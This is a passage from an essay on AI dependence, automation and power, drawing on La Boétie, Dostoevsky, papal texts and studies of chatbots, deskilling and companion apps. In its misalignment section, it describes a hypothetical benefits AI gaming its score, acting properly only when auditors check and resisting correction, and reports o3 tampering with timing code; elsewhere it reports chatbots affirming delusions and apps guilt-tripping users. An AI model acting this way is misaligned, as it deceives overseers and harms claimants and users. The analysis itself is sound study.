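The American labour share has drifted downwards since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, though a falling share is also what the early stages of Restrepo's world might look like. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of large companies with few employees, and national totals can't be used to separate these influences from AI. The measure also leaves out most of what self-employed people earn.

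AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres, and the sellers of that equipment have made very large profits, which count as income from capital. If the investment boom ended, the labour share might recover for a while, even though AI would be no less able to do people's work.

Total pay can also rise while labour's share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 110 and total pay from 50 to 54, pay rises by 8 per cent but the labour share drops from 50 to about 49 per cent. To tell whether workers are becoming less necessary, economists would need to know whether pay lags furthest behind output in the industries that automate most, and whether employers there can now withstand a strike.

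## Dependence on AI for judgement and company

People can give up their freedom voluntarily, and may enjoy the result, whereas translators don't choose to lose their jobs to cheaper machines and nobody consents to a coup. This kind of dependence could spread to a majority more easily than forced labour could, because nobody has to enforce it.

### Why people might accept a master

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie was about eighteen when he wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, probably in 1548. He asked why millions of people obey one tyrant, who has only two eyes and two hands and relies on other subjects to spy on the people and beat them. He argued that the people would not have to fight the tyrant, because he would fall if they stopped helping him. In Harry Kurz's 1942 English translation, La Boétie writes, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

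La Boétie attributes their obedience mainly to custom. The first generation submits to force, but its children have known nothing else and serve willingly. He compares them to horses that at first bite the bit and later enjoy showing off their harness. He also blames pleasure. When the people of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there instead of stationing an army, and never had to use force against them again. La Boétie adds that a small group profits from its access to the ruler and so has a reason to keep him in power.

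He assumes that people would want freedom if they had tasted it, but Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor thinks they have tasted it and dislike it. In *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to earth in sixteenth-century Seville and the inquisitor, an aged cardinal, arrests him. The inquisitor complains that Christ thought too highly of people when he left them free. Most of them find it a torment to decide for themselves what is right, so they will surrender their freedom to the Church and say "Make us your slaves, but feed us". They will even bring it their secret questions of conscience, and will gladly believe the answers because this spares them the agony of choosing. Christ says nothing and kisses him. Dostoevsky, a devout Christian, did not intend the inquisitor's argument to prevail, but he made it a powerful one.

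If La Boétie is right, people who have drifted into depending on AI should want to stop once they see what they have lost, whereas the inquisitor would expect them to carry on even then.

### Four kinds of dependence

Everyone depends on things they could not make or replace, and most of this dependence is harmless. To distinguish it from something more like servitude, it helps to ask whether people can do without the thing, whether they can check it, and whether they can choose an alternative.

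| | Can they do without it? | Can they check it? | Can they choose otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a tool | Yes, with more effort | Yes | Yes |
| Deskilling | Not as well as before | Less and less | Yes, but they must relearn the skill |
| Addiction | Yes, but with distress | Yes | Only with great difficulty |
| Surrender of judgement | Perhaps | They no longer try | They no longer consider it |

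Dependence can take the form of reliance, deskilling, compulsion or surrendered judgement. An accountant relies on a spreadsheet but can work through a column by hand if a total looks wrong. A driver who has lost the habit of reading maps is deskilled but can still see when the satnav's route leads into a river. A gambler may understand the odds and still be unable to stop. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a marriage, and does whatever it recommends, has surrendered their judgement even if they have lost no skill and feel no craving.

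La Boétie's remedy suits some of these cases better than others. A person who has surrendered judgement to AI could take it back by deciding to and, unlike a tyrant's subject, would not need a million others to do the same. But deciding to stop using AI does not restore skills a person has already lost.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and learning, held at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils, divided into three groups, attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session the teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without help. According to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), one group practised with textbooks and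 notes, and another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which teachers had given the correct solutions and instructed to offer hints rather than answers.

During practice, the GPT Base pupils scored 48 per cent higher than those with textbooks, and the GPT Tutor pupils 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as that group.

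This may be because most GPT Base pupils, according to the chat logs, just asked for the answer, and many copied it down although it was right only 51 per cent of the time. The pupils also thought they had learned as much as everyone else, so they had not noticed the problem and could not have corrected it.

These pupils failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had. The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted. The study covered one school and one subject when chatbots were new. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm, but pupils who copy correct answers still don't practise solving the problems.

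Other evidence suggests that AI can teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. Its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human tutors' group, but in a study of this size that does not show the two kinds of hint are equally good. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, on AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if the rules forbid it to supply answers.

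Good design can therefore prevent the loss that Bastani and colleagues found. But although GPT Tutor greatly improved pupils' practice results, it did not improve their exam results, so schools should not judge such systems by how well pupils do while using them. And a pupil who gets only hints at school can go home and ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer, as the Grand Inquisitor would expect most pupils to do.

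### Doctors who found fewer growths

If AI can stop beginners from learning, it might also weaken the skills of experts. Doctors who perform colonoscopies use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the proportion of examinations that found an adenoma by a fifth.

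In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors found adenomas without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Before then, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

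This would be a very fast loss of skill. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covers 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor, though the doctors would also have used it in some examinations that the study left out. So little exposure probably didn't undo decades of practice, but it might have made them less attentive on days without the software.

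Something other than AI may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was below their old rate without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. If they had only grown dependent on AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials were already doing worse on their unassisted examinations. Different patients or busier days could also explain these figures. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

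A longer study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Among experienced doctors, it went from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 per cent. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

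A small study can miss a real decline, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. But the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are precise enough to be informative. These doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were estimated at between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before, while Budzyń and colleagues' best estimate for adenomas was 0.69. The studies used different measures and the Polish estimate has a wide margin of error, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, deskilling on the Polish scale now looks less likely to be typical.

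*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on retained skill in only one study, the Polish one, and evidently did not count the Norwegian trial. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a separate study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring.

### What people ask Claude to decide

Surrendering judgement affects more of a person's life than losing some of a narrow skill like finding polyps, which leaves doctors free to run their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this surrender in 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

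The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each. Claude rated the conversations from "none" to "severe" and summarised them, so that nobody had to read private messages. In a check, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a case rated "moderate" might really be "mild".

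Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. Potential harm of at least moderate severity appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about two-fifths of the total. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in about one in 2,100 conversations, and had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. They regard these as minimum figures, because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot.

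Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, emojis included, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. Others asked whether to shower or eat first, or asked Claude to think for them. Moderate or severe reliance appeared in 3,850 conversations, about one in 400. Many of these users had little other support, so without Claude some may have had nobody to turn to.

A few users addressed Claude as "Master" and described themselves as its servant or possession. This is the most literal language of slavery in the study, but it is poor evidence of servitude because some of it came from role-play, some appeared in code comments, and other users made Claude call *them* master. Someone who enjoys playing a servant for an evening has lost less freedom than the person who cannot decide whether to shower. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose submissive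 relationships and that deference need not disempower anyone.

The study contains some evidence for both La Boétie's and the inquisitor's views on whether people want this. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Users give these ratings before they learn how the advice turned out, which may explain part of the difference. Most users who came to believe in conspiracies against them kept believing, so they saw nothing to regret.

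The share of rated conversations that were troubling also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed over that period.

### Companions and persuasion

Many people now use chatbots as friends or partners. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations with the potential for harm, users with a strong emotional attachment to Claude were more likely to show signs of actual harm. But their data cannot show whether attachment caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may be more prone to both.

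In a four-week trial published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School have found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to a person does.

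De Freitas and colleagues also found, in a 2025 paper on popular companion apps, that more than a third of the apps' replies to a goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In their experiments, such replies kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than pleasure. This pressure bears directly on whether users can choose otherwise. The apps also resemble Cyrus's taverns, in that somebody else profits from the pastime.

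An assistant that people trust could change their opinions as well as their habits. In an experiment published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models set up to persuade them. The conversations noticeably shifted opinions, and more than a third of the effect remained in a follow-up a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

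However, people who change their minds because of good evidence are using their judgement, so being persuaded is not servitude. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, for at least two months. Claude, a similar technology, did the opposite for the users who asked it to confirm their suspicions. The difference between persuasion and servitude depends on whether people can and do check what the chatbot tells them. If they stop checking, whoever controls the assistant gains the kind of unchecked power that Pettit calls domination.

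### Writing, calculators and maps

Long before AI, people worried that new tools would weaken their thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king rejects the invention of writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being wise. Writing did reduce the need to memorise, but hardly anyone would give it up for a better memory.

Calculators caused similar alarm in schools. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching mostly kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, although average fourth-graders did worse. As with GPT Tutor, the effect depended largely on how and when teachers used the tool.

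The fear about maps has some support. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that people who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. In the small group they tested again three years later, heavier users' spatial memory had declined more. But Sharma and colleagues do not think people with satellite navigation are disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

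By that standard, the comparison works well for many uses of AI. Someone who can no longer format a spreadsheet or remember the rules for commas has lost little, and can usually tell whether the result is right. The doctors are an intermediate case. Their patients need the adenomas found, whether by a person or by AI, and if AI does so reliably, the main danger is that the software will someday fail or miss something.

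The comparison with a calculator fails when people use AI to decide what is true, whom to trust or how to live. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves its user able to judge whether the sum was worth doing. A chatbot can do the sum, recommend what to do with the answer and reassure a user who doubts the recommendation. It can therefore take over the abilities people need to notice that they depend on it too much.

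A chatbot can also flatter. Socrates complains in the *Phaedrus* that written words just repeat themselves when someone questions them. That limitation also prevents a book from adapting to a reader's delusion. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted users' view of reality mostly by agreeing with what they already believed, and only rarely by inventing things.

### How close this comes to servitude

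Researchers have found fairly mild effects in large groups, and severe effects are rare. The Turkish pupils missed part of what a few lessons could have taught them, while people who consult a chatbot before almost every action have lost something much more important. It would be absurd to call the pupils slaves, but the word is defensible for the second group, in the sense that people have long spoken of slaves to drink.

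Nobody knows how many people are in the second group. The figure of about one in 400 is for conversations. The share of people could be smaller, because a heavily dependent person has many conversations, or larger, because someone can be dependent for months and reveal it in only a few chats. Claude's users are also not typical of everyone who uses AI, and companion apps may attract more people at risk. Even so, these numbers would have to be hugely wrong for the group to include most of Claude's users, let alone most of humanity.

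It is even less certain how long the effects last. Bastani and colleagues tested pupils within the same session, the Polish study covered six months, and Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time. The Norwegian trial ran longer and found no lasting harm.

La Boétie thought that servitude takes hold in people who have never known anything else, so he would not have expected to find it in the Polish doctors, who had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. Children who start using chatbots at six will have no such earlier experience to compare with, and they might not miss a skill they never had. Similarly, the pupils with GPT Base did not notice how little they had learned. Only an exam without the chatbot revealed it, and schools can keep setting such exams.

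## Whether misuse is the right name for the cause

Tolentino blamed misuse, but much of the harm described so far involves no misuse in the usual sense. An employer who switches to cheaper machine translation breaks no rule, and a pupil who copies an answer from a chatbot uses it in a way its makers allow. If bad conduct isn't the main cause, telling people to behave better won't prevent most of the harm.

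People who worry about AI disagree about whether the danger comes from what people do with a neutral tool, how companies design and own the tool, or how the AI system itself behaves. Suppose, for example, that a ministry lets an AI system decide who receives disability benefit, and the system turns down some people who qualify. Many of them have no other income, so whoever or whatever controls the decision has great power over them.

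### A tool that people can use badly

Pope Francis presented the first view to the leaders of the G7 on 14 June 2024, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. In the speech, which the Vatican published in Portuguese as *Papa Francisco participa da sessão do G7 sobre inteligência artificial* (2024), he began by observing that AI is above all an instrument. He said it is natural to conclude that its benefits and harms depend on how people use it, as with every earlier tool. His example was the flint knife, which our ancestors used to cut hides for clothing and to kill one another.

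In the benefits office, a minister might order officials to make the system reject claims from districts that voted for the opposition. The same software would have processed those claims fairly under an honest minister. This is misuse in the plainest sense and fits Tolentino's warning well, and it is clear who is responsible.

But Francis immediately qualified the comparison. A person who uses a knife controls it completely, he said, whereas AI can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of human beings. He added that neither the users of advanced AI nor even the programmers who set its original aims will fully control whether it is used well. A well-meaning official could therefore do everything right and still get a bad result.

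Francis also distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine can choose among possibilities by applying fixed criteria or statistics, he said, but only a person can decide, which takes practical wisdom. He described software that helps judges decide whether to move a prisoner to house arrest by predicting the risk of another crime. The software may draw on the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit record, and an old unpaid parking fine might count against the prisoner. This can happen without the judge misusing the software. Francis said humanity would face a future without hope if people lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines. This is the closest he came to Tolentino's image of slavery, though he did not speak of slavery himself.

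Later in the speech he said that no innovation is neutral, because technology gives power to some people and withholds it from others. But he ended by returning to how people use AI, saying that everyone must use it well and that politics must make this possible. These statements are compatible if designing a system counts as using technology. The tool view is then still tenable, but "misuse" covers so many people and actions that the word no longer helps much to identify what went wrong.

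### Choices built into the system

Pope Leo gives more weight to Francis's qualification than to the comparison with a knife. In paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that AI is not morally neutral, because every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. He says a system that treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people with no chance to appeal, is "not merely a tool" for people to use well. Paragraph 102 lists access to public services among the decisions that institutions may hand over entirely to machines.

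The choice of measure can itself do harm. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid. On a strict setting, the system catches 80 of the 100 invalid claims but also rejects 90 valid ones. On a lenient setting, it catches only 50 invalid claims but rejects just 9 valid ones. A ministry that measures only improper payments will prefer the strict setting, which lets through 20 invalid claims instead of 50. If it counted every mistake equally, it would prefer the lenient setting, which makes 59 mistakes instead of 110. Choosing the strict setting wrongly denies 81 more people their benefit, though nobody has abused the system. If only one in ten of those wrongly rejected appeals, the ministry will hear from about nine people and may think the system is working well.

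Something similar happened in Australia between 2015 and 2019 under a scheme called Robodebt, which used simple automated arithmetic rather than AI. The government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefit while out of work would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and could receive a demand for money they didn't owe. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Front-line staff could have done little to prevent this by using the software more carefully, because the fault was in the method.

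Leo explains in paragraph 103 why such harm can last. When an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody answers for the judgement, the exclusion looks objective and people find it hard to challenge. Politicians can also escape responsibility by presenting a choice about whom to help as a technical result.

Human caseworkers have prejudices too, and may be inconsistent. An AI system can apply the same rule to everyone, and officials who find a mistake can correct it for everyone at once. This is a considerable advantage, and Leo accepts that AI can improve services. But until someone finds the mistake, it affects every claimant, whereas a harsh caseworker harms only the people assigned to them. Because the warning is about most people, faults of design matter more to it than the malice of individual users.

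Leo also addresses ownership, writing in paragraph 108 that AI tends to amplify the power of people who already have money, expertise and data. If a private supplier owns the benefits system and the ministry cannot inspect or replace it, the supplier can change who gets paid by issuing an update, without a vote in parliament. In paragraph 109 Leo asks who can train these models and who is "merely subjected to them". He proposes managing data as a shared good, since many people contribute to it.

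The statement that technology is never neutral isn't very informative by itself, because it is true even of a hammer, which is better for driving nails than for most other purposes. The more important question is how far the design and ownership of a system restrict what a conscientious user can do with it. A caseworker who can see only a score and a button marked "refuse" has very little freedom, whereas someone with a hammer is almost entirely free in how they use it.

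In paragraph 112 of the encyclical, Leo writes, "The risk extends beyond the misuse of certain technologies." He worries more about a culture that values people by their efficiency. This does not contradict Tolentino, who is not known to have called misuse the only danger. But anyone who accepts the encyclical's argument should find "misuse" too narrow, unless Tolentino meant it as broadly as *Antiqua et nova* does in its paragraph on medicine.

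### Aims that nobody chose

Misuse and bad design both leave people in charge of what AI does. Some researchers fear misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that neither its makers nor its users intended. Leo supplies one premise of this argument in paragraph 98, though he does not make the argument himself. He writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", since developers create a framework in which the intelligence grows rather than designing every detail. Much of what happens inside these systems remains unknown, so developers cannot simply look up what a system has learned to pursue.

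Paul Christiano helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, a method behind most chatbots. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His worry starts with training, which rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. He thinks models are learning to game the grading.

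Suppose the ministry's system earns a higher score for closing cases quickly with few successful appeals. Its designers expect it to do this by making good decisions. But many seriously ill people give up when asked for yet another document, so the system could raise its score by requesting one and then recording the claim as withdrawn. This could happen without any minister ordering it or any designer wanting it, and officials who looked at the figures would be pleased. If the system also learned to recognise the kinds of cases that auditors check, it could handle those properly and auditors would find nothing wrong.

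The ministry could still switch this system off once it discovered the problem. A takeover would require far more capable systems that people relied on in many more places. If training gave such a system its highest scores when nobody corrected it, the system could learn to hide its behaviour, gain access to more computers and money, and keep people from changing it.

There is good evidence for the early part of this argument. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that when it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the code that timed its work, so the program appeared to be very fast when it wasn't. The step from cheating on a test to taking power is an inference, since nobody can observe a takeover in advance. But Christiano's forecast has a date, so people will be able to judge it by November 2029.

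If he is right, the owners of AI would be subject to it too. In the imagined city where one firm pays almost everyone, the owner could lose control of the payments and be no safer than the nurse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related point in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), saying that fascism isn't the worst case because it "is still human". A human dictator grows old and needs at least a few allies, but an AI system might have neither limit.

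"Slaves" is an awkward word for the victims of such a takeover, since many people who fear one expect something worse than servitude. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reports that people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. "Misuse" fits even less well, because a company that released a system it didn't understand would be reckless but might have had no bad purpose.

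### Floridi and Dignum on talk of catastrophe

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, thinks this fear is a distraction. In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for a foundation of Italian scholars in North America, he argues that AI has separated the ability to complete a task from the understanding a person would need to do it. He says his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands as much as his grandmother's coffee pot. He regards people who promise that AI will solve everything and people who predict that it will destroy everyone as allies, because both assume that it is an intelligence on its way to surpassing ours. In his view, both draw attention away from dull and concrete problems such as bias and accountability.

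He was blunter in an interview published on 3 December. Garcia (2026) quotes him in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* as calling the theory of an AI apocalypse the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden who served with Floridi on the European Commission's expert group on AI, takes a similar position. She told the Portuguese newspaper *SOL* that no scientific evidence shows AI will exterminate humanity, and that the danger comes from the companies spreading this story rather than from machines developing a will of their own (Alexandre, 2026, *Não há evidência científica de que a IA vá exterminar a humanidade*).

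In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball also attributes the story to the AI industry. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez argues in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* (2026) that the elite who control AI stir up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will leave them alone. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a September briefing for journalists where three Spanish specialists discussed whether the warnings were a marketing campaign and whether financial interests lay behind calls to slow down.

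The fear could be profitable, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising its power, and debates about extinction take up time that legislators could spend on benefits systems. Diéguez's version is harder to establish, because frightened governments might well regulate more. Lobbying would be better evidence than speeches. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim considered much weaker than its rival, which gives Diéguez's suspicion some support.

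However, a profitable claim can still be true, and some people have given up money or position to make it. Geoffrey Hinton, who said at the Toronto event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Companies also profit from persuading customers that their products are safe, so commercial interest is not enough to determine which warnings to believe.

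Floridi's argument about understanding also doesn't answer most of Christiano's worry, which is about training that rewards the wrong behaviour. A chess program doesn't need to understand chess to win, and a benefits system doesn't need to understand claimants, or have a will of its own, to learn that more paperwork makes them give up. Floridi and Dignum do have a good answer to stories about machines becoming conscious. Dignum's request for evidence of extermination is a stronger objection, because the case for extermination depends on several steps that nobody has observed.

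None of this weakens Tolentino's warning much, because the warning is about what people do. He didn't mention rogue machines, and he has no product to sell. Floridi's own concerns even support a warning of this kind. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa* (2026), he calls AI an extremely powerful tool that people are right to fear in some ways, and says the real fears concern data, the environment and who controls what. He also holds that the people who design, buy and deploy AI remain responsible for it, so he would not let the ministry blame its software. He adds that people are reshaping the world to fit AI. A benefits form with no box for an unusual illness would be an example.

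Floridi's objection does apply to the scale of the cardinal's language. A "new civilization" of slaves is as sweeping as the catastrophes he complains about, and a working appeals office would help someone wrongly refused a benefit more than a striking phrase would. But a phrase that makes people ask who controls AI might help create such an office.

### Pope Leo's answer on "fake news"

Leo takes the warnings about AI more seriously than Floridi does. In late September he said he did not think they were "fake news", as some had claimed. He appeared to be referring to President Donald Trump, who had dismissed AI leaders' warnings about the speed of development as a hoax by political opponents, according to Euronews' *Papa Leão XIV rejeita ideia de “fake news” e contraria Trump* (2026). Leo also called for an urgent ethical response, according to RTP's *Papa Leão XIV alerta para os perigos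 reais da Inteligência Artificial* (2026).

On this point, Leo agrees with some of the executives whose power he criticises in the encyclical. His positions are consistent, since a company can be right about a danger and still be the wrong body to manage it. But his answer is weak evidence about takeover, because he has no special knowledge of how models behave and can take warnings seriously without accepting Christiano's forecast or anyone else's.

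### What each account would change

If the harm lies in use, the main remedies are education and rules for users. The ministry could teach its staff to question the system, record who gave it each instruction, and prosecute a minister who used it against opponents. Tolentino's proposals, from libraries to universities that take part in developing AI, are mostly educational. They are worth having, but education helps only people who can use what they learn. A caseworker who must approve 100 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each, and even a thoughtful person will accept most of the system's recommendations at that pace.

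If the harm comes from how the system is designed and who owns it, the ministry should act before any caseworker sees it. The ministry could count wrongful refusals as well as improper payments, test the system on past claims, and let disabled people help choose what it measures. Each claimant would need an explanation and an appeal to a person with the power and time to overrule the machine. The ministry would also need auditors and a second supplier, as the imagined city did. In paragraphs 105 and 106, Leo asks for clear responsibility at every stage, independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace. But a slower pace also hurts people who need money while they wait for a decision.

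Misalignment also requires technical safety work. Researchers would have to test whether the system games its score, watch for changes in its behaviour when auditors are present, and limit which records and accounts it can access. The ministry would need enough trained staff to take over if officials had to shut the system down. An appeals office would catch some of the damage, but it couldn't help people whose claims the system had recorded as withdrawn unless someone knew to look for them.

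Leo thinks technical work is insufficient. In paragraph 107 he objects that the people who control AI will impose their own moral vision if they alone decide which values it should follow. An AI system that perfectly obeyed the ministry would still be dangerous to claimants under the vindictive minister. But technical work is still needed, because a public body that chose excellent values would achieve little if the system only appeared to follow them.

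The remedies can also conflict. Spreading powerful models widely would weaken the companies that own them, in line with the encyclical's argument about monopoly. But it would also let more people misuse them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Keeping the strongest models in a few well-guarded companies makes misuse less likely but gives those companies more power over everyone else. How far to restrict access depends on whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger, so the dispute over causes has practical consequences.

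On 30 October, Leo warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. In the benefits office, legal personhood might let the ministry and its supplier treat a wrongful refusal as the system's fault. Leo's principle rules that out, whichever account of the cause is correct. Human oversight is harder to guarantee if Christiano is right, because people cannot oversee a system that successfully deceives them.

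He also told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice are missing, especially international ones. This goes well beyond asking people to use AI properly. A government can require appeals in its own benefits office, but it may have no authority over a foreign company that trained the model. An international body with the power to inspect such companies could help with misuse, design and misalignment, but would probably take years to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created a body of inspectors, opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, which took longer than the three years in Christiano's warning.
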